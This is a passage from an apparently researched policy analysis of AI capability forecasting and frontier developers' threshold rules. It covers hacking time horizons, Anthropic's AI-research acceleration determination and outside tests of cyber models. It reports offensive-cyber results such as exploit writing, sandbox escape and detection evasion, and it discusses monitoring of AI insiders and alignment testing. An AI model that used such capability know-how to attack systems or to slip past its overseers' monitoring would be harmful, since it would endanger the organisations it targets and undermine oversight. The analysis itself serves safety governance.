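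The straight line was the slowest-growing candidate. Others included an exponential, y = a + be^(ct), and a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which rises towards infinity as the date t approaches t₀. Another candidate used one straight line for reasoning models such as o1 and a second for the rest.

The two separate lines did best overall on three of the measures: Epoch's general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematical ability. Reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate, and curves that agree over six months can differ widely two years later.

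The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. In early 2024 nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because developers hadn't released any. A forecaster at that time would have extended the slower line and underestimated the models that followed. Testing curves on past data helps forecasters choose between shapes that someone has already thought of, but it can't help them anticipate a new way of training models.

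Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, which may explain the steadier progress, although Epoch had only about a year of data from before the change. A forecaster who used only this benchmark would have reached a very different view of overall AI progress.

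### How forecasts of hacking ability turned out

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber time horizon, a measure of hacking ability, was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

The difference between the first two estimates is already large. Over a year, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9.

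AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes almost five doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview came out about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and never failed AISI's 8-hour tasks under the same token limit. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it came out, and AISI has only six tasks of that length. Still, a planner who relied on either rate would have expected such a model much later.

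AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended too heavily on any one model. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. This was a good check of how well the line described past models, but it didn't include the next two models. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that it doesn't show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold.

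AISI couldn't tell whether the two new models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. METR's results for software tasks didn't help much. AISI calculated from them a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, but adding one model rarely changes a fitted line much.

#### The starting date and the starting level

The period a forecaster chooses can change the estimated doubling time as much as new data does. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models on hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's software results, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months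 for recent models, compared with the original 7 months.

A long period includes more models, but many of them are irrelevant if developers now train models differently. A short period avoids that problem but includes only a handful of models. The better choice depends on whether the recent causes of progress will last, which forecasters can't determine from the statistics alone. *METR Time Horizons* charts a possible return to 7-month doublings by the end of 2026.

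Two forecasters can also agree on how fast models are improving but disagree on how capable they are now. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) described a June 2025 estimate based on five hacking benchmarks. The estimate put the doubling time at about 5 months, close to Lyptus's later figure and AISI's figure for February, and gave the best models of the time a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes.

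Lyptus found a horizon of about 3 hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026. Lyptus's growth rate implies a horizon of roughly 70 minutes in June 2025, more than ten times Peters's figure. Closing that gap would take about 20 months at the same rate. The two studies used different tasks and conditions (Peters's tests were single-shot, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens), so both may be right about what they measured. But predicting when a model will reach an 8-hour horizon requires a starting horizon as well as a growth rate, and here the starting horizon is the bigger source of error.

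### The Mythos jump

Anthropic introduced its own capability index with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It adapted Epoch's method and used results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the index's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 is at about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview is at about 161 in April, though these values are approximate because they were read from a graph. The earlier trend of 15.5 points a year would have added only 2.6 points in those two months, so the 8-point rise is about three times what the trend implied. By thezvi's rule of thumb, if Opus 4.6 solved a task 30% of the time, a model with the expected gain would solve it 38% of the time, and one with the actual gain would solve it 57% of the time.

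Anthropic measured the change in slope by fitting one line to its models before a chosen break and another to those after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, the same scores give slopes of 15.7 and 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3. The higher ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, so it has much the same weakness as a forecast from 27% and 76%.

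The result also depends on when Anthropic chose to announce the model. Eight points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been 24.

Anthropic removed groups of models and benchmarks to see whether the result held. It also refitted the index at each past release date to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it appeared. The error bars for Mythos Preview were still large, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster rate would continue.

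Anthropic released its next model, Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the old trend line, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Anyone who had projected the Mythos jump onto Anthropic's next model would have been badly wrong. The company was selling models of different sizes, and Mythos was the larger kind, so a forecast for a successor has to specify which model the successor follows.

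#### A jump or a steeper slope

Mythos Preview's score could have reflected a one-time gain, after which Anthropic's models would improve at their old rate from a higher level, or the start of faster improvement. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training computation, neither of which would make the next models improve faster.

In November, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 said, as quoted by thezvi, that the trend was "now better modeled by a change of slope than the one-time jump" that Anthropic had reported before. The card estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was at least 2 times in 32 of 100 refits.

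If Anthropic's old rate was 15.5 points a year, the two readings give the same score for April 2026 but forecasts almost 14 points apart for a year later. By the five-point rule, that is nearly a sevenfold difference in the odds of success at a given task. Anthropic needed seven months and several more models before it could say which reading fitted better. A developer that had to decide in May whether to restrict its next model would have had to plan for both.

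#### The public index

Progress on Epoch's public index sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. Outside estimates reported by Todd put Mythos Preview roughly on that trend, although Epoch had not given it an official score at the time. On Anthropic's index, the same model represented about six months of progress in two months.

These estimates rely on the same tests, because the outside estimate converts Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, as a comment on Todd's article points out. Todd adds that the conversion probably made Mythos Preview's score slightly too high, because Anthropic set its scale using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch did.

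The technology writer Ramez Naam, who made the conversion, concluded that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. He thought Anthropic had caught up and the industry as a whole hadn't accelerated. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed that the comparison was meaningful. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought it was meaningful but still favoured comparing Claude models with earlier Claude models, which had always done worse on the index than their rivals. If Mythos no longer did, he argued, expectations for the next Claude should rise.

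Both comparisons seem useful, for different decisions. A government that wants to know when any company's model might cross a threshold should look at the best model in the industry. Anthropic should give more weight to its own trend when deciding what safeguards its next model needs. Steady progress across the industry would have done little to reassure a company whose models had just made six months' worth of progress in two months.

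### When one dangerous skill moves ahead of the trend

A capability index can rise steadily while one skill jumps, if that skill is only a small part of the index. Todd says Epoch's index combines 37 benchmarks. Suppose two of them tested hacking, and a new model gained 20 points on those two and 3 points on the other 35. A simple average would rise by 3.9 points instead of 3. Epoch's method isn't a simple average, but the effect is similar. At 15 points a year, the extra 0.9 equals about three weeks of ordinary progress.

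Training aimed at a particular skill can cause such a jump. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspected that neither a research breakthrough nor larger-scale initial training was the main reason Mythos Preview was so good at hacking. He thought it was probably the first model that a developer had seriously trained on hacking by reinforcement learning. This was an outsider's guess, but if he was right, a scaling law based on the amount of computation would not have accounted for the cause, which was how Anthropic used that computation.

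Claude Opus 5 provides some evidence that a general score can also overpredict a specific skill. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index, slightly above the 161 of Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 couldn't chain many exploits together as Mythos 5 could. Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on hacking tasks, but Zvi suspects that its smaller size also mattered, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from training. Whatever the cause, two models with almost the same general score differed on one of the most dangerous skills. A forecast of Opus 5's hacking ability from its index score would have been too high, and a formula fitted to models like Opus 5 would have underestimated Mythos 5.

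Some skills may also be easier to improve than others. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so reward a model automatically during training. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. Writing exploits is much closer to the tasks that a computer can check.

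Even steady improvement in a skill can produce a jump in the score, if the test requires a long series of successes and the tester counts only completed attacks. An attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, takes 32 steps. If a model had a 90% chance of success at each step, independently of the others, it would complete all 32 about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish about 19% of the time, and at 98% about 52%.

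Something like this may have happened with Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range. *How good is Mythos?* argues that its success did not imply a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had already come very close. Developers can watch for this by recording the average number of steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes. The danger may still jump when a model first finishes, because an attacker who needs the whole network gains little from a model that always stops at step 28.

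A narrower index is clearly better than a general one. Epoch AI's hacking index put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend, a jump that the general index hid. The size of the jump is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Even within hacking, different abilities can improve at different rates. In a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, AISI found one that performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. That put it 4 months behind the best models on the short tasks and 7 months behind on the simulated networks.

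Epoch's hacking index mostly measures how well models write exploits for known flaws. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a big step forward in finding unknown ones. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after some of the organisations had started using the model. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort, so the organisations may have found more flaws partly because they searched much harder. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

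OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to be able both to find flaws and to write exploits for them, and a forecast based on Epoch's hacking index would mostly cover writing exploits. A model could be 7 months ahead of trend at writing exploits but no better than expected at finding flaws.

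## Threshold rules that count untested or future models

Developers' written policies differ on whether a forecast about the next model obliges them to act. Under some policies, developers treat a tested model's score as a warning about later models. Under others, they use such scores to decide which new models can skip the full tests.

### Google DeepMind's safety buffer

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. A model that passes an alert threshold may still be well short of the level, but the alert is a forecast that a model could reach it before the company next runs its tests. The distance between the alert threshold and the level is the safety buffer.

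In 2025 Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one of its hacking capability levels but hadn't reached the level itself. The company thought revised models that didn't exist yet might reach it in the next few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

How big the buffer should be depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. Suppose a level corresponds to a time horizon T, horizons double every d months, and tests are g months apart. Ignoring test error, the alert threshold should be no higher than:

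A = T ÷ 2^(g/d)

If the capability level is set at 8-hour tasks and models are tested every six months, the alert threshold would be about 4.8 hours using the doubling time of 8 months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025, or 3.3 hours using its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. Neither alert would have been triggered before Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the institute's 8-hour tasks about half a year after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had managed 16 minutes. An alert threshold low enough to give warning of that jump would have been triggered by Sonnet 4.5 itself, at one-thirtieth of the capability level. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress speeds up, but the company has to notice the faster progress first.

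The company also asks whether a model "has met or will meet" a level. Testers can check whether the model has met the level by running it again. Whether it will meet the level depends on the company's plans for the model, such as further fine-tuning or better tools, so outsiders can't check this without knowing those plans.

### Updates that skip the full tests

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. Incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) are covered if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Otherwise, OpenAI can rely on what it already knows about the earlier or larger model.

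That is a reasonable default, since retesting every small update would use up time that testers need for new models. But OpenAI can only discover an unexpected increase by testing for one, so the rule only works if OpenAI runs at least some quick benchmarks on every update. Model size is a poor substitute for testing, since GPT-5-thinking-mini beat the full GPT-5-thinking on OpenAI's cyber range. The word "unexpectedly" is also odd, because an update that OpenAI expected to be much more capable deserves testing just as much, though the "plausible chance" wording should cover that case.

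Anthropic used to have numerical triggers for fully assessing a new model. Its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed, meaning either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute adjusts training computation for better methods, so twice the computation with a method twice as efficient counts as a fourfold rise. Because Anthropic counted from the last fully assessed model, two successive doublings of effective compute would trigger new tests even if neither did alone.

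The rule was clear but crude. Anthropic measured fine-tuning in months because it had no good way to measure the effect. The compute trigger was equally crude, because a fairly small training run aimed at hacking could add more danger than a much larger general one.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one built around Risk Reports, which assess its models as of a set date, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such goal, which was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic finished in October 2026. When a goal has a date, work on safeguards starts regardless of what the next model can do.

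When Anthropic releases a model between Risk Reports, it bases its risk argument on how the new model differs from earlier ones. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model's greater capabilities had weakened some earlier claims about misalignment risk but hadn't overturned the conclusions. thezvi likes this format but worries that Anthropic will keep repeating an old argument while dismissing each small change. The fourfold rule partly addressed that problem, because small changes eventually added up and triggered a new assessment.

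### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, lets them use similarity to do less testing. A developer compares its new model with a "safe reference model", which must normally have been through the full risk assessment itself. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

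1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick, relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
3. The developer knows of no difference in the models' design, capabilities or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

A developer whose model qualifies does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. This can save a lot of work on a family of closely related models.

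Under Google DeepMind's buffer, by contrast, the company prepares safeguards when a tested model is close to a capability level, because later models may be similar or better. Both rules rely on a resemblance between models, but a developer that wrongly exempts a model may release something dangerous without a proper test, while one that wrongly prepares safeguards wastes money and may inconvenience some users.

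The two decisions should therefore require different degrees of similarity. Suppose a reference model scores 40 on a hacking test, the level that calls for stronger safeguards is 60, and the developer estimates from quick benchmarks that a new model would score 42, give or take 15. The new model could score as high as 57, so the developer can't claim that it's no more dangerous than the reference. But 57 is below 60, so the stronger safeguards aren't justified yet. The developer should run the full tests on the new model. If the uncertainty were 20 points, the new model could score as high as 62, and the developer should also strengthen its safeguards while it runs the tests.

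The developer should treat uncertainty the same way in both decisions, by looking at the top of the range. If it used only the best estimates, it would compare 42 with 40, call the models similar, and skip the outside tests.

The Code partly accounts for this with a provision that developers allow for measurement error when they compare models. But quick benchmarks can miss a real difference if both models get full scores or one refuses more often. A developer that wants an exemption should have to show that its benchmark could have detected a difference.

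### Anthropic's AI research threshold

A forecast alone can satisfy Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up the development of better AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff for a similar price. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline rate.

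The second route requires doubled progress. Automation, rather than extra staff or computation, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic compares its pace with both the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.

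Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because experiments still need computing power and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that progress would go about 1.75 times faster if AI in effect made staff work four times as fast. If that relationship is a power law, staff would have to work about 5.6 times as fast for progress to double. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide progress, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

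The second route also differs from most thresholds because Anthropic needs scores from a series of models to measure acceleration, whereas it can test a single model for a skill such as writing exploits. The newest scores matter most, and they often come from models that nobody outside the company has used.

#### Which models the estimates describe

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

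In its review of Mythos 5.2, thezvi attributes the 1.9 to Model 4, the newest of the internal models that METR covered. But METR's own sentence, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and in The Indian Express, describes growth across Anthropic's models. The 1.9 isn't a test result for Model 4, though Model 4 is one of the latest points in the trend and may have a large effect on it.

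Likewise, the 1.88 in the Mythos 5.2 system card and the 32 of 100 refits that reached 2 describe how much faster Anthropic's index had been rising. They don't measure how much Mythos 5.2 itself speeds up research. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 in separate work.

Including unreleased models noticeably changes the results. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi thinks the public scores alone could still support a one-time jump with Mythos, but that this reading is untenable once the internal models are included.

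Other choices change the estimate even more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The 1.4 estimate suggests that some of the apparent acceleration may depend on how Anthropic's earlier models compared with other companies' models, but it doesn't refute the 1.9 estimate, because Anthropic could have sped up more than its rivals.

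| Estimate of speed-up | Where it comes from | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from the private August risk report | Progress up to mid-July 2026 |
| 1.7 | Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's trend, without some newer unreleased models |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's November report | Anthropic's trend since October 2025, including unreleased models |
| 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Mythos 5.2 system card | Anthropic's trend as estimated for the card |
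| 1.4 | METR's November report | The trend with other companies' models included |

All of these estimates rely on benchmarks with clear answers. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that such benchmarks may exaggerate real improvement and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline makes later progress look faster, which is a serious problem for a threshold that refers to the fastest progress Anthropic had previously sustained.

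#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers, but says none of them can explain why the faster pace lasted.

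Anthropic's measured speed-up includes the effect of causes other than AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI contributes 0.72 and other causes contribute 0.18. Without the added help from AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old rate, so that help multiplies the pace by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. On this calculation, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate for AI's added help to double it.

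This rough calculation probably understates AI's total effect, because researchers were already getting some help from AI during the baseline period. But it affects the argument about Mythos 5.2. Thezvi reports that Anthropic claimed in the card that internal use of the model doesn't speed up its overall AI research by a factor of 2. An overall trend of 1.88, or even 2.1, wouldn't contradict that claim if other causes contributed part of the increase.

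The policy is less demanding in one respect, since it requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic could meet the threshold even if AI alone didn't double the pace. How much less demanding the policy is depends on the baseline. METR's central figures are about 1.6 relative to the pace Anthropic would expect without the extra AI help, and 1.9 relative to its actual earlier progress. Both are below 2, but they are too uncertain to be conclusive.

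#### The August assessment

Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In its August risk report, it judged that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because models were scoring too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further gains.

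In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, which can affect the result of a small survey.

METR then reviewed the August report with access to a private version. It agreed that the July 15 models the report covered posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall.

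Zinner adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed by July. That's a defensible reading of what Anthropic had observed, given the uncertainty in the 1.97 figure, but under the policy it's enough for Anthropic to expect to cross the threshold. A company that puts its pace at 1.97 and thinks it will keep rising should expect to reach 2 quite soon.

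#### One paragraph, three versions

The finding came from a prospectus that Anthropic had filed while preparing to sell shares to the public. A prospectus describes a company's business and the risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's.

On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amended filing on November 2, it added that this had already occurred and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, and that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

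The Mythos 5.2 system card is dated November 9. In it, Anthropic said it didn't think Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The statements in the card and the filing, made one day apart, are compatible because Anthropic was assessing one model in the card and forecasting the company's progress in the filing.

Removing the sentence about current models doesn't mean that Anthropic had changed its mind about them, because the new text says the determination rests on something else. But a reader who saw only the card would have thought the threshold was still unmet, and someone who saw just a headline about the filing might have thought Mythos 5.2 had met it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

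#### The charge that Anthropic had already crossed

thezvi accuses Anthropic of gaslighting readers about Mythos 5.2. If the threshold is 2 and almost a third of the refits reach it, the argument goes, Anthropic can't rule out a crossing and must treat the model as having reached the threshold. thezvi also thinks the limitations that Anthropic listed in the card would be fairly easy to overcome, and calls the reasoning "motivated".

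thezvi isn't alone in thinking that Anthropic had crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that it looked as if the company had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi. Her view doesn't conflict with that of the researchers who leaned the other way about July, because the new report covered progress up to October.

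The argument from the refits has two weaknesses. First, thezvi applies a "cannot rule out" standard, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex, to a rule worded "observe or expect", and people don't normally say they expect a result that appears in 32 of 100 refits. Second, the 32 isn't a reliable estimate of the probability that Anthropic had met the threshold, because refitting the trend captures some of the statistical uncertainty but not the uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused or whether the benchmarks exaggerate real progress.

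A "cannot rule out" standard might be the better rule for an early-warning threshold, and if so, Anthropic should change its policy to say that. Under the policy as written, critics have a better argument about timing. Anthropic could have made a determination based on what it expected, without waiting to learn whether Mythos 5.2 or any other current model had reached 2. It published the determination only in November, after months of estimates just below 2.

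In August, thezvi had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic would change the threshold or find some way to ignore the event. Anthropic did declare the threshold met, which counts against the prediction, but whether it ignored the event depends on what it did next.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic justified the determination by the wording of its policy, which applies the threshold when the company observes or expects the acceleration. It estimated internally that the pace might increase further. The filing separately mentions "lagging indicators" to explain why Anthropic might notice an acceleration late. Zinner sees this as an argument for counting expectations. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, researchers have already done the work that produced the new model, so a company that waits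 for a clear trend will apply its safeguards late.

This is a good reason to have an "expect" clause. It's harder to judge whether Anthropic used the clause well, because it didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. OpenAI also didn't name a model or a date in its December 2025 warning about hacking, but it did publish the scores behind the warning. Zinner points out that Anthropic kept METR from publicly discussing some material, including forecasts for future models.

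Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. The public therefore has a judgement from outsiders who saw the data, but can't check their reasoning.

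Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

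The second reason has some merit, because publishing the causes of an acceleration could spread it. It applies much less to a forecast of the overall pace. Anthropic could publish a range and a date without revealing how it trains its models, and outsiders could later compare the forecast with what happened.

A company selling shares has a legal incentive to warn investors of anything that might go wrong, so it may disclose a threshold crossing more readily in the prospectus than in a safety document. The statement could still be true, but this incentive is also a reason to want the fuller report.

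#### What the determination changed

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop developing models. According to Zinner, the company's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Anthropic also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The policy lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

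In a post on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but said that even a short wait would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to allow more time to improve safeguards. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

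The 14-day waiting period avoids much of the difficulty with the threshold because it covers every new frontier model. Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether a particular model doubles the pace of research or whether an earlier model's results apply to it. Two weeks is a noticeable part of the gap between models, since Models 2, 3 and 4 all finished training between July and October. But staff can keep using the previous model during the wait, so if that model already provides most of the speed-up, progress will slow only a little.

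## Company results, outside tests and government restrictions

Most of the evidence behind threshold decisions comes from the company that built the model. Unlike outsiders, the developer can test a model during training, run a version that almost never refuses, and search its own training data for leaked test answers. It also sees the results first. OpenAI issued its August warning about Astra after only a few days of tests, almost four weeks before customers got the model. An outside group could have given that warning only if OpenAI had shared the model with it.

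But the company also picks the tests, the harness and the budget, and decides which results to publish. Often nobody else can repeat the tests, because the tasks are private or the tested version never goes on sale.

An outsider can't correct for a company's bias by marking every company score down, or every score up, because the same company can have reasons to want both high and low scores. A high hacking score helps the company market the model, especially to security firms that want the best tool available. A low score lets it avoid expensive safeguards, a delayed launch and customers annoyed by refusals.

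A company that advertises a dangerous skill for publicity can also bring restrictions on itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", though he granted that there was some truth in it. Two months later the government imposed controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline.

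### Irregular's tests of Astra

Irregular ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of hacking tasks. The most realistic is FrontierCyber, which has 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets a goal, and testers can verify whether it succeeded. Nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. The table gives success rates for the separate parts of Irregular's assessment.

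| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks in many stages) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

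The overall gap of 23 percentage points on FrontierCyber is good outside support for OpenAI's claim that Astra is a large step up. With this many challenges, luck can't explain the gap. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 31 points.

The difficulty labels are less reliable as a guide to what is hard for these models. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

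Astra was no better than Sol at evading detection, at least on these short tasks. An attacker on a monitored network needs that skill, so Astra's large gains in other skills may overstate how much more dangerous it is to an organisation with good security staff.

Irregular and OpenAI also describe the limits of Astra's ability differently. OpenAI says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". Irregular found new flaws in widely used software too, including one in a database system that let Astra run its own code on the server. But it concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In Irregular's test, Astra's browser attack worked with the browser's content sandbox switched off, and a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to escape that sandbox. In OpenAI's expert-led test, however,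 Astra's browser attack ran commands on the computer itself.

These findings can both be right. OpenAI's experts may have got more out of the model, and "well-protected" may be a lower bar than "fully hardened". Irregular's work confirms the jump in ability but not the Critical classification, because OpenAI's definition of Critical uses the word "hardened". It doesn't refute the classification either, since a failed attack might have succeeded with more time.

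OpenAI and the outside tester Irregular seem to disagree about GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised version of Astra. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, while Irregular reportedly judged the two broadly comparable. These findings may not conflict much. If Irregular used the same 226 challenges and each model solved about 38% of them, chance alone could shift the gap by about 9 points either way, enough to hide an advantage as large as the 6.1 points OpenAI reported on ExploitGym. The models could also differ mainly on skills that only OpenAI tested. Irregular's finding is probably more useful for decisions about access, because it means that a vetted GPT-6 Cyber user doesn't get far more hacking capability than an Astra user whose requests aren't blocked.

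### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. It had tested the model directly, so it didn't need to infer the model's abilities from another model's results. The dispute was about whether the tests supported Anthropic's claims.

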